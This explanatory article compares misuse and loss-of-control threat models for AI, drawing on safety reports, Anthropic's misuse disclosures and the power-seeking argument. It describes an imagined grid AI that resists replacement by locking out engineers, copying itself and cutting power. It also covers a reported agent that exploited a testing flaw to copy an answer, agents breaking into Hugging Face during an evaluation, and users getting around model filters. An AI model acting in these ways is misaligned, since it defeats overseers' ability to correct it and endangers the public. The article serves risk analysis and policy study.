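# Bad actors and loss of control: two threat models in the debate about AI risk

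## What do "bad actor" and "loss of control" mean in debates about AI?

Debates about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) focus on two fears. One is that people will deliberately use AI systems to do great harm. The other is that AI systems will act against the people who build and run them, and that nobody will manage to stop them. Many researchers have both fears but treat them separately, because the causes differ and a measure that addresses one may do nothing about the other. Each fear has its own threat model, a term from computer security for an account of who or what causes a harm, by what steps, and with what means.

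Suppose software breaks into the control-room computers of dozens of power companies within an hour, and half a continent loses electricity for three weeks in January.

In one version of this story, a militant group wanted to cause the blackout but lacked the skill, so it told an AI system to plan and run the intrusions, and the system followed those instructions.

In the other version, an AI system acted without orders from anyone. A power company had put it in charge of balancing supply and demand, and training had left it with a goal its developers hadn't intended. When engineers decided to replace the system, it locked them out, copied itself to other companies' computers, and cut the power to the places where people were trying to shut it down.

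### The basic terms

The militant group is a *bad actor*, meaning a person, group or state that deliberately uses AI to cause serious harm. Its actions are *misuse*, which is harm that a human user or operator intends and AI helps cause. Misuse doesn't require the AI system to malfunction. If anything, a model that follows instructions well is more useful to the group. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) therefore see a tension between the two threats in *Misalignment or misuse?*. They argue that many current techniques for making AI systems do what people want plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although some techniques could in principle avoid this.

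Developers try to prevent misuse with *safeguards*, measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as refusals, filters and account bans. Filters and bans work only while the developer controls access to the model. Developers give up that control when they release an *open-weight model*, because anyone can download, run and modify its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, that developers cannot recall such a model after release. Its safeguards are also easier to remove, and people can run it where nobody is monitoring them.

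*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with AI than with the other resources available, such as the internet. If the militant group already had hackers who could have blacked out the region with ordinary tools, the uplift was close to zero, even if an AI system carried out every step. The uplift was much larger if the group's members could barely write a script, because nearly all of their ability to cause the blackout then came from AI. In uplift studies, researchers estimate this difference by giving some people access to a model and comparing their performance on a task with a baseline, such as the performance of people who have only the internet.

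In the version without a militant group, the trouble starts with *misalignment*, a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or operators want. It ends in *loss of control*, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. A system can be misaligned while people still control it. Bengio and colleagues recall an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. Nobody intended that output, so the chatbot was misaligned in their sense, but nobody had lost control of it. Loss of control can also happen without misalignment, since a person could deliberately instruct an AI system to escape human control.

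There is less agreement about how bad things must get before "loss of control" applies. Bengio and colleagues reserve the phrase for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and in February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for it. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), published in September by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, sets a lower threshold, applying the phrase when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel was responding to an incident that summer, in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the February report and co-chairs the panel, said that a misaligned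 goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it had all come together in a real system. People stopped the incident, so it was not loss of control in the stricter sense. Whether it meets the panel's definition is less clear, because that depends on whether humans could reliably stop the agents, and the panel doubts that people can count on stopping more capable ones.

Authors also disagree about who counts as a bad actor. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company Google DeepMind approaches AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of mental work). It defines misuse as a user instructing an AI system to cause harm against the intent of its developer. Read literally, that leaves out a government that builds its own system to attack a neighbour's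 power grid, since the developer intends the harm. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* uses a much wider category, which includes any use of AI that violates laws and democratic values, such as censorship and surveillance.

### Where the distinction came from

Ten years ago, researchers who worried about AI systems going wrong mostly spoke of accidents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of an AI system. Their running example was a fictional office-cleaning robot. If its objective mentions only cleaning, it may knock over a vase because doing so is faster. If its designers reward it for an environment free of messes, it may disable its vision so that it finds none. The researchers thought that invoking superintelligent machines could make the discussion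 needlessly speculative, and they preferred to start from practical faults in existing methods. They supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy but left it to others.

Two of the six authors, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, later helped write *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which reported on a workshop held in Oxford the year before. Brundage, Avin and colleagues used intent to distinguish their subject from AI safety research, which dealt with unintended harm. They covered people who use AI to achieve outcomes that are harmful from the victim's point of view. Looking about five years ahead, they expected AI to lower the cost of attacks that had needed human labour and expertise, and so to let more people carry them out, which is an early form of the idea of uplift. They considered mass unemployment, and races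 in which well-meaning competitors cut corners on safety, to be real and urgent problems but outside their scope.

By February 2019, the split between misuse and accidents had become "a prevailing approach", according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They thought it missed a great deal because both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. One of their examples is a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. Uber's self-driving unit was also under pressure to impress a new chief executive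 who was reportedly thinking of cutting it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe called the missing category structural risk. The test is whether changing the behaviour of a single person or system would much reduce the danger. If it wouldn't, the cause lies in the incentives around them. Their example is the European railways of 1914. On one contested reading, interlocking timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise their armies fully or not at all, which helped bring on the First World War, even though the trains ran as their builders intended.

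The accident category then began to come apart. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, named four sources of risk, each with a different kind of cause:

- malicious use, which is intentional
- an AI race, in which competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems (environmental or structural)
- organisational risks, such as a leak from a careless laboratory (accidental)
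- rogue AIs, which may deceive people or seek power (internal to the AI system)

OpenAI's vocabulary changed in a similar way. *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists "misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption", and a later OpenAI list has "misaligned AI" in place of the accidents. The new term changes the meaning, because "accident" suggests a machine that has failed, whereas a misaligned system may work extremely well towards something that nobody wanted.

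Governments adopted a two-part version in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a note on the meeting's scope, listed two main subjects: misuse, in which new AI capabilities help a bad actor, and loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to align with their values. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other forums, on the ground that existing international and domestic processes were already handling them. The pairing therefore reflected how institutions divided the work as well as a view about how AI goes wrong. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union warned of "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control".

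### How current schemes sort the risks

Nearly all current schemes for classifying AI risk include both threats, but they differ in what they call each threat and which other risks they group with it.

| Scheme | A human intends the harm | An AI system acts against its developers or operators | Other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Misuse | Part of "accidents" | Other accidents; structural risk |
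| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Malicious use | Rogue AIs | AI race; organisational risks |
| UK government, 2023 | Misuse | Loss of control | Left to other forums |
| OpenAI | Human misuse | Misaligned AI | Societal disruption |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Misuse | Misalignment | Mistakes; structural risks |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Malicious use | Loss of control, under "malfunctions" | Reliability, also under "malfunctions"; systemic risks |

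Shah and colleagues group risks by which party, if any, has bad intent, because that determines what a developer should do. Against a hostile user, the developer restricts access to dangerous capabilities, watches for suspicious requests and protects the model from theft. Against a hostile AI system, the developer first tries to train the hostility out, then limits the system's permissions and monitors it constantly, as a company might do with an employee it doesn't trust. Shah and colleagues treat loss of control as an outcome rather than a category, and place the unintended, active kind under misalignment.

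They also confine misalignment to harm that the AI system causes "knowingly" against the developer's intent. They use the word very broadly, to include even an "instinctive" bias that the model has learned, so the system doesn't have to be scheming. They warn that their areas overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious human to help it smuggle out its own parameters, which would be both misuse and misalignment. The AI researcher Richard Ngo goes further in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, arguing that once AI systems act as agents, the two will look identical in many ways except at the very start.

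Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, alongside invented facts, flawed code and misleading advice. They count any failure of a system to operate as its developer or user intended as a malfunction, and nobody intends a system to evade shutdown or make up a citation. The label fits less well when somebody sets an AI system loose on purpose, a case they also mention. Hendrycks and colleagues classify the deliberate release of uncontrolled agents as malicious use.

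### Risks that belong to neither threat model

A blackout can also happen without an adversary. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an AI agent running a power grid doesn't know that one transmission line needs maintenance. It overloads the line, which burns out and causes a blackout. No human wanted this, and the system was not pursuing anything its operators would have objected to. Shah and colleagues call this a mistake. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because testing and other standard safety engineering should work about as well on AI errors as on human ones. Everyday chatbot errors are also mistakes in this sense.

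Job losses fall outside both threat models because an employer who replaces staff with an AI system need not wish anyone harm, and the system may be doing exactly what the employer bought it for. Bengio and colleagues class the effect on labour markets as a systemic risk, which arises when AI spreads through an economy and changes how people and organisations behave. They partly cover what they call passive loss of control under the same heading, because it involves people coming to rely on AI for important decisions without any system having resisted them.

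Some structural risks are as serious as anything a bad actor could do. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a state that uses AI to track its rival's missiles and submarines so closely that the rival fears losing its ability to strike back, and escalates first in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve autonomous weapons. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to create.

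## What has to happen for a bad actor to cause a catastrophe with AI?

The militant group in the blackout example got everything it needed from one AI system. Most people who want to cause mass harm would need more. They would have to get access to a capable model, get real help from it, obtain whatever the model cannot supply, and carry out the attack, all before anyone stopped them. Analysts call this series of steps a *risk chain*. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper on how European law should treat a biological AI model, divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent.

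AI could lead more people to try, help more of them succeed, or make each successful attempt deadlier, and any of these can happen without the others. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates them separately, using the probability terms of British intelligence assessments. It rates AI-assisted planning as "likely or probable" to increase both the number of attempts and the share that succeed, but rates an increase in severity as only a "realistic possibility".

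### From intention to attack

Even very violent groups rarely want to kill on the largest scale. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian point out that most terrorist organisations want political or symbolic effects. An epidemic could also kill their own supporters. And a group may decide that familiar weapons are good enough. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

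Someone who wants to cause mass death also needs access to a model that is good enough to help. Developers can refuse service to entire countries, ban accounts and limit their most capable models to approved customers, but determined users find ways around these controls or turn to open-weight models.

A person with access to a model may still get no useful help from it. The model may refuse, give a wrong answer, or repeat what the person could have found with a search engine. The person also has to recognise a bad answer. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) suggest in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. In controlled trials so far, AI has helped novices more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work.

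A language model can't hand over materials, equipment or a private place to work. It also can't easily pass on *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to write down. Byman and Subrahmanian add trust, coordination, secrecy, money and real-world experience to the list. A group that plans a complicated attack needs members who will keep quiet for months, and a chatbot can't confirm that any of them will. The list is much shorter for a cyberattack, because an AI system can write the tools and run them itself.

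Then the attackers have to carry out the plan, which AI can improve without making them any calmer. According to Byman and Subrahmanian, untrained people often fail at this point because of stress, inexperience or logistical incompetence.

Somebody may notice the plot at any step. An AI company may spot the requests, a supplier may query an order, a colleague may report odd behaviour, or the police may already be watching. Groups that experiment with a new weapon expose themselves more than groups that buy rifles, which is one reason terrorists tend to be conservative about technology. The police can also use AI to search messages, payments and travel records. But if the weapon is a contagious agent, arresting the attacker after its release does not stop the disease from spreading.

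### Who might try

The chain varies by attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes an attacker by six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the weapon or target, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The table below is a rough generalisation about five kinds of actor, and every row has exceptions.

| Actor | Usual motive | Skill | Money | Patience |
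|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individual | Grievance, ideology or notoriety | Usually low | Little | Varies, often short |
| Criminal group | Profit | High in its own trade | Up to millions of dollars | As long as the work pays |
| Terrorist organisation | Political or religious change | Mixed, with few scientists | Usually modest | Months or years |
| Skilled insider | Grievance, ideology or outside pressure | High | Little, but has an employer's equipment | Can wait for an opportunity |
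| State | Military or political advantage | High | The most | Years |

Terrorist groups have spent widely varying amounts on their attacks. Zhang draws on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars. The September 11 attacks in 2001 cost roughly $900,000, also in 2026 dollars. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $69 million on its sarin programme.

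According to Chan and colleagues, AI mainly gives a lone individual information and help with troubleshooting, and the individual still has to do the physical work. Byman and Subrahmanian expect a modest rise in the competence of such people rather than a wave of sophisticated attacks. They cite a November 2025 bombing in Delhi, for which prosecutors reportedly allege that the main accused learned about explosives from YouTube and ChatGPT. Uplift is hard to measure outside an experiment, and in this case nobody can easily tell what ChatGPT added to the information from YouTube.

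Criminal groups that break into companies for ransom can attack more companies if AI does the tedious work. They have little reason to want a catastrophe, because they need victims who can pay. The danger is that they disable something vital by accident or sell their tools to someone with other aims.

Terrorist organisations can do more with the same information than an individual can, because they can pool skills and equipment. But they are also cautious, because a weapon that fails wastes scarce money, embarrasses the group and may lead the police to it. Byman and Subrahmanian see more danger in cults and in what the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) calls nihilistic violent extremists, who hate society at large, want it to collapse and have no supporters to lose.

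A skilled insider, such as a scientist in a laboratory that handles dangerous organisms, may need very little from AI. The insider has already passed the background checks and has a legitimate reason to be in the building. Chan and colleagues therefore expect safeguards on the model to work less well against insiders. Zhang gives a related example, a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone with access to a shared university laboratory. This person has less than $1,000 to spend and could be labelled a "low-resource actor", but that label would hide the training and laboratory access that make them dangerous.

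States are already highly capable, so their relative gain from AI may be small. Their absolute gain could still be larger than any other actor's, because a state can combine a modest improvement with specialist staff, private data and automated laboratories. A state could also pass its capabilities to a militant group, though Byman and Subrahmanian think fear of escalation and the risk that the group will do something its sponsor didn't want limit this.

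AI developers disagree about which of these people to guard against. Zhang compared the published safety policies of twelve developers and found that OpenAI mentions "novice" actors with a basic technical background, while the coding company Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no particular attacker. A company that tests whether its model helps novices learns little about whether it would help an expert team. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

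### Motive and ability

Much of the worry about small groups and individuals goes back to *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in *Wired* magazine by Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that the weapons of the twentieth century had been hard to get, because nuclear weapons needed rare materials and protected information, and chemical and biological programmes tended to be large. He thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither big facilities nor rare materials, so knowledge alone would be enough to use them. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought self-replication made the danger worse, because an engineered organism, unlike a bomb, can multiply.

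Joy was thinking of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people with homemade bombs over 17 years and gravely injured one of Joy's friends. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," Joy wrote.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up Joy's argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), which quotes Joy at length. Amodei adds that mass destruction needs both motive and ability, and suspects that the two may be negatively correlated. Somebody who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Very few such people want to kill many strangers. A disturbed loner who does want to can carry out a school shooting but probably can't make a biological weapon.

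Powerful AI could break this link by giving the loner the expert's ability without the expert's career or temperament. Amodei is mainly worried about a model that goes beyond reciting facts and guides an average person through a long process over weeks or months, helping whenever something goes wrong, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer.

Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which doesn't look like a negative correlation. Amodei replies that this is expected if successful attacks require high ability, since less able people would drop out before anyone counted them. For crimes that need little skill, such as school shootings, he thinks less able people are among the perpetrators. His reply is reasonable, but it means we can't tell from a list of successful terrorists whether he is right. We would need to know how many people wanted to commit such an attack but gave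 up because they couldn't, and nobody has a good count.

His three historical cases support him to different degrees. Kaczynski evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, so he had the patience and discipline that Amodei expects a disturbed loner to lack. He had his training in the wrong field, which is the gap that an AI tutor might fill. (A man who bombed people because he hated technology might also have refused to use one.)

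The second case is Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks, which killed five people. He already had the training and the laboratory, so AI would have added little. Amodei says that contagious agents were beyond the abilities of all the attackers he names. That is less obvious for a professional microbiologist than for a cult, and Ivins may simply not have wanted an epidemic. If so, his case shows that someone able to do enormous harm may choose to do less.

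Aum Shinrikyo had motive, money and trained scientists. It killed 14 people with sarin in the Tokyo subway and injured hundreds more, but its biological weapons programme failed. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) describes the cult's chemical and biological programmes, based on interviews and correspondence with its former leaders. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who led the project, explained the difference in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He said a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". The biological programme failed even though Seiichi Endo, who ran it, had studied virology at Kyoto University. Amodei's essay mistakenly calls Endo the leader of the cult.

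Amodei takes this as evidence that lack of ability kept Aum from doing worse, and that AI could now reduce the ability needed. It also counts against Joy's claim that knowledge alone would be enough, because Endo knew a good deal. Whether a model could have made the programme succeed depends on how much practical skill it can teach through a screen. One cult can't settle the matter, but there are few others to study, which is partly why *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, treats Aum as a key data point.

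### Would they choose such an attack, and finish it?

Amodei says the best objection, which he has rarely seen raised, is that few bad actors may want to use a model for a biological attack even if it could help them. Most individual attackers are disturbed people who behave unpredictably. A biological weapon could infect its maker, doesn't suit the military fantasies that many violent people have, and is hard to aim at a chosen victim. The work might also take months even with an AI guide, and most disturbed people can't stick to anything for that long.

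Failed predictions give the objection some weight. After Aum's attacks, several senior American public figures and political scientists forecast that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) looks back on those forecasts about 25 years later, and no attack on the scale they feared had happened by then. The forecasters may have overestimated how many people wanted to carry out such an attack or underestimated how hard it was, and the record doesn't show which. Amodei worries about what happens when attacks become easier and just as many people want to carry them out.

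He thinks the lack of interest is "very flimsy protection" because the motives of disturbed people can change for no visible reason. He notes that murderers seem to copy one another. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, with no new technology to explain the shift. If he is right about the copying, one successful biological attack could make the method attractive to people who had never considered it. He also points out that ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were.

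Zhang offers some evidence of how long attackers persist, from a database of terrorism cases in the United States in which 272 cases had usable information on timing. About a quarter of those plots took 20 days or less from planning to attack, but another quarter took 286 days or more. So a plot that lasts most of a year is not unusual among people who get far enough to leave a court record. The figures leave out people who gave up early, and they mix organised groups with individuals, so we can't infer from them how long a disturbed loner would persist with something as tedious as laboratory work.

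Amodei's main reply is that across millions of people and a few years, there is a serious risk that somebody will carry out a major attack. He would still bet against an attack happening immediately after one becomes widely possible.

Some invented figures show how much the risk depends on the share of people who would attempt an attack. Suppose 300 million people have a model that could guide them through one, and each year one in 30 million of them chooses to attack and persists. That makes 30 serious attempts in three years. If each has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 26%. If the rate is instead one in 3 billion, the expected number of attempts falls to 0.3, and the chance of a success to about 0.3%. In a survey or crime statistics, both rates would look like almost nobody, and there is no good way to tell them apart in advance.

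So the objection lowers the estimate of the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and the reply works only if the rate is not too small. The risk also depends on the chance that an attempt succeeds, which safeguards and the difficulty of building the weapon can both reduce. This chance is easier to study than the motives of people who haven't yet acted.

### What Anthropic found among its own users

For evidence of what people have tried, the most detailed recent source is a company that sells the models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas:

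- cyber operations
- influence operations
- surveillance
- scams and fraud
- biological misuse
- conventional weapons development
- illicit distillation, in which another developer secretly collects a model's answers to train its own

The users included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals looking for money, commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. They did not include the central figure in Amodei's argument, the disturbed loner who wants to kill as many people as possible.

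Anthropic saw the clearest uplift in cyber operations. It reported that a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns against many victims. It judged that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier. This is an expert estimate rather than a measurement, because there was no comparison group, but it fits the idea that AI helps most with work it can do itself.

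Anthropic had not reported on conventional weapons before. It describes six cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In the Yemeni case, a group used Anthropic's model Claude in place of human software engineers while working on a guided rocket and two missile programmes. The group test-fired a rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours the users returned to ask Claude why. Anthropic found no evidence that they had put a working weapon into service. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a report for the *New York Times*, Volz concluded from the context that the group was the Houthis, an Iranian-backed militia.

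Three more cases involved building weapons software. A user in China drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. A small freelance team in Russia worked on a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without a human decision. The swarm itself flew only in simulation. Another user in China built software for suppressing air defences and changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The last two cases concerned a Russian buyer of restricted goods and a Chinese writer who gathered intelligence on foreign weapons.

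The people building weapons software already had relevant expertise and access to hardware, so they had solved the part of the problem that a model can't. They used AI to save time and staff. They look much more like the organised groups and states in Chan and colleagues' account than like novices whom AI had raised to expert level.

### The biological cases

Anthropic describes five biological cases involving working scientists, whose names, institutions and countries it withheld. It says it does not claim that they intended harm. Biological research is often *dual use*, meaning that the same work can help make a vaccine or a weapon.

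In one case, the company's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus more harmful, and a military research institute was to host it. In another, a researcher spent weeks planning risky work on a different virus but could get help only from older, weaker models. Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical and the uplift limited. A third user got a newer model to write an entire grant application in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the research focused on weakening a virus. In the remaining two cases, researchers in state-supported programmes worked on toxins. The filters largely did not interfere, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential.

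These cases complicate the start of the risk chain because, in a state programme, the person using the AI may not be the one who intends harm. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A company that read such a researcher's messages could learn everything the researcher knew and still not learn what the work was for.

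Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Volz about the blocked grant application: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Two outside experts who read the report before publication went beyond what Anthropic said it could establish, though they may be right. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, saw "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thought the report gave real-world support to fears that bad actors were covertly using AI to build dangerous pathogens. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

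### How much the report can show

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, and says they aren't typical. They therefore can't show how common misuse is or whether it is growing. They also include only activity that Anthropic detected on its own models, which leaves out anyone who evaded detection or ran an open-weight model on their own computer.

The company also has an interest in how readers take the report. It was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*), and a list of thwarted plots makes its safeguards look good and its models look powerful. But the report also includes several embarrassing failures, which a pure advertisement would have left out.

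"Disrupted" usually means that Anthropic banned the accounts it could find, improved its detection and told the authorities or other companies when it thought this appropriate. That doesn't always end the activity. In the grant application case, the operator of the service behind the request regained access within days of the ban, and Claude later gave editorial help with the same line of research. The group in Yemen had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

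The day after the report came out, David Stiefel, who directs biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, assessed it more calmly in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026). He complains that debates about AI and biology tend to split between people who see little to worry about and people who see an existential threat, with little evidence on either side. He thinks the report establishes that some people will try to misuse AI. He wants readers neither to dismiss the findings nor to overreact, and he considers the risks manageable as long as safeguards keep up with the technology.

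The evidence supports Stiefel's view on cyberattacks, fraud and weapons software. On biology, it supports only the narrower claim that scientists in sensitive programmes want these models enough to get around the rules. Stiefel finds it most encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempts described in its report. But a company can describe only the attempts it detected, so the report doesn't show whether Anthropic caught nearly all attempts or only one in ten.

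## What has to happen for people to lose control of an AI system?

An AI system can act against the people who run it without any human wanting the harm. Researchers usually name three conditions for this: the system must be able to undermine human control, it must be disposed to do so, and its deployment must give it the chance.

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report lists abilities that would help a system undermine control, including hacking, persuasion, copying itself to new computers, building other AI systems, and recognising its own situation. A system wouldn't need all of them. The grid-balancing system in the blackout example had to hack and copy itself, but it didn't have to persuade anyone.

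Disposition means what a system tends to do when it has several options. The term does not imply consciousness or malice. Disposition is probably the hardest of the three to measure, because a system that behaves well in a thousand tests can still behave badly in a situation nobody thought to test.

The chance of losing control of an AI system depends mostly on people, who decide which tools and passwords it gets, whether it can reach the internet, and whether anyone is watching it.

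If one condition is missing, little happens. In 2023 an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT, an agent that ran on an OpenAI model, and told it to destroy humanity. Its instructions gave it the disposition to do harm and internet access gave it the chance, but it was so incapable that it did little more than look up nuclear weapons and post threats on Twitter. A current coding agent with a company's administrator password may have the ability and the chance to do great damage, but it does none as long as it sticks to its work.

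The conditions aren't independent, though. A system that is good at hacking can break out of its confinement and so create its own opportunity. Anyone who estimates the three probabilities separately and multiplies them will therefore tend to underestimate the overall risk.

### Passive and active loss of control

All this applies to what the 2025 report calls *active* loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, for example by hiding what it is doing or resisting shutdown. In *passive* loss of control, people stop exercising control even though no system resists them. They may trust the system too much, find its decisions too fast or complicated to check, or fear that a competitor will overtake them if they slow down.

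Suppose that for ten years a power company's engineers approve whatever its AI system recommends for the grid, and in that time everyone who could balance the grid by hand retires. The off switch still works, but nobody dares to use it because the lights would go out. Even if the system had no hacking skills or bad disposition, the company would have lost control of it.

The 2025 report divides active loss of control into two kinds. In the deliberate kind, somebody designs or instructs the system to undermine control. ChaosGPT was a feeble attempt at this. In the unintended kind, the system undermines control because it is misaligned. The 2026 edition also covers both kinds.

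These distinctions affect which remedies work. Better alignment training could prevent the unintended, active kind, but it won't stop someone who wants a rogue system and can retrain an open-weight model. It also does little about the expertise lost when engineers retire. The passive kind can make the active kind worse, because a company that can't operate without a system will hesitate to shut it down when it misbehaves.

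### Where a bad disposition could come from

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its goals into it line by line. They usually reward outputs that score well, and this shapes what the system tends to do. Training can go wrong in several ways.

*Goal misspecification* happens when developers reward something other than what they want. If the power company scores its grid system on the number of outages customers report, the system can improve its score by making the complaints line hard to reach.

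*Reward hacking* means exploiting such a gap to get a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recalls a decade-old example from a boat-racing game, in which an agent collected the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course. It also describes a recent case in which an agent tasked with recreating a software package exploited an unknown flaw in the testing interface to get at the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. In its reasoning beforehand, the agent questioned whether this was allowed and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." The reward matters more than the cheating itself, because training makes a system more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

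A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a video game that rewarded them for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents could still jump over obstacles as well as before, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

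None of this gives a system a reason to resist its operators. The boat went in circles, and anyone could have switched it off. Showing that such failures could lead to a system that fights for control requires a further argument.

### The power-seeking argument

Steve Omohundro set out an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea widely known in *Superintelligence* (2014). Applied to current training methods, it goes roughly like this:

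1. Developers train a system to reach many different goals, such as writing an app or designing a drug, in longer and longer tasks.
2. Some means help with nearly every goal. Money, computing power and access are useful for designing drugs and for running warehouses, and a system that someone has switched off achieves nothing.
3. Training therefore rewards the system for acquiring such means, and it learns a general tendency to seek them.
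4. The system's goals differ from what people want, because of misspecification, misgeneralisation or something else.
5. People who noticed the difference would correct the system or shut it down, so it has a reason to hide the difference and resist them.
6. If the system is capable enough, it succeeds, and people can't regain control.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the fifth step with a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to keep people away from its off switch, even if it doesn't value its own survival, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off.

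The argument can be made with probabilities instead of certainties. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probability that each premise of a similar argument would hold by 2070, assuming the earlier premises did. He gave 65% to advanced, goal-directed systems becoming feasible, 80% to strong incentives to build them, and 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than versions that seek power but still look attractive to deploy. He then gave 65% to some of these systems seeking power and doing enormous damage, 40% to this disempowering nearly all of humanity, and 95% to that being an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%, though he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Most of the disagreement is about the middle premises. Raising the third estimate from 40% to 80% would double the result.

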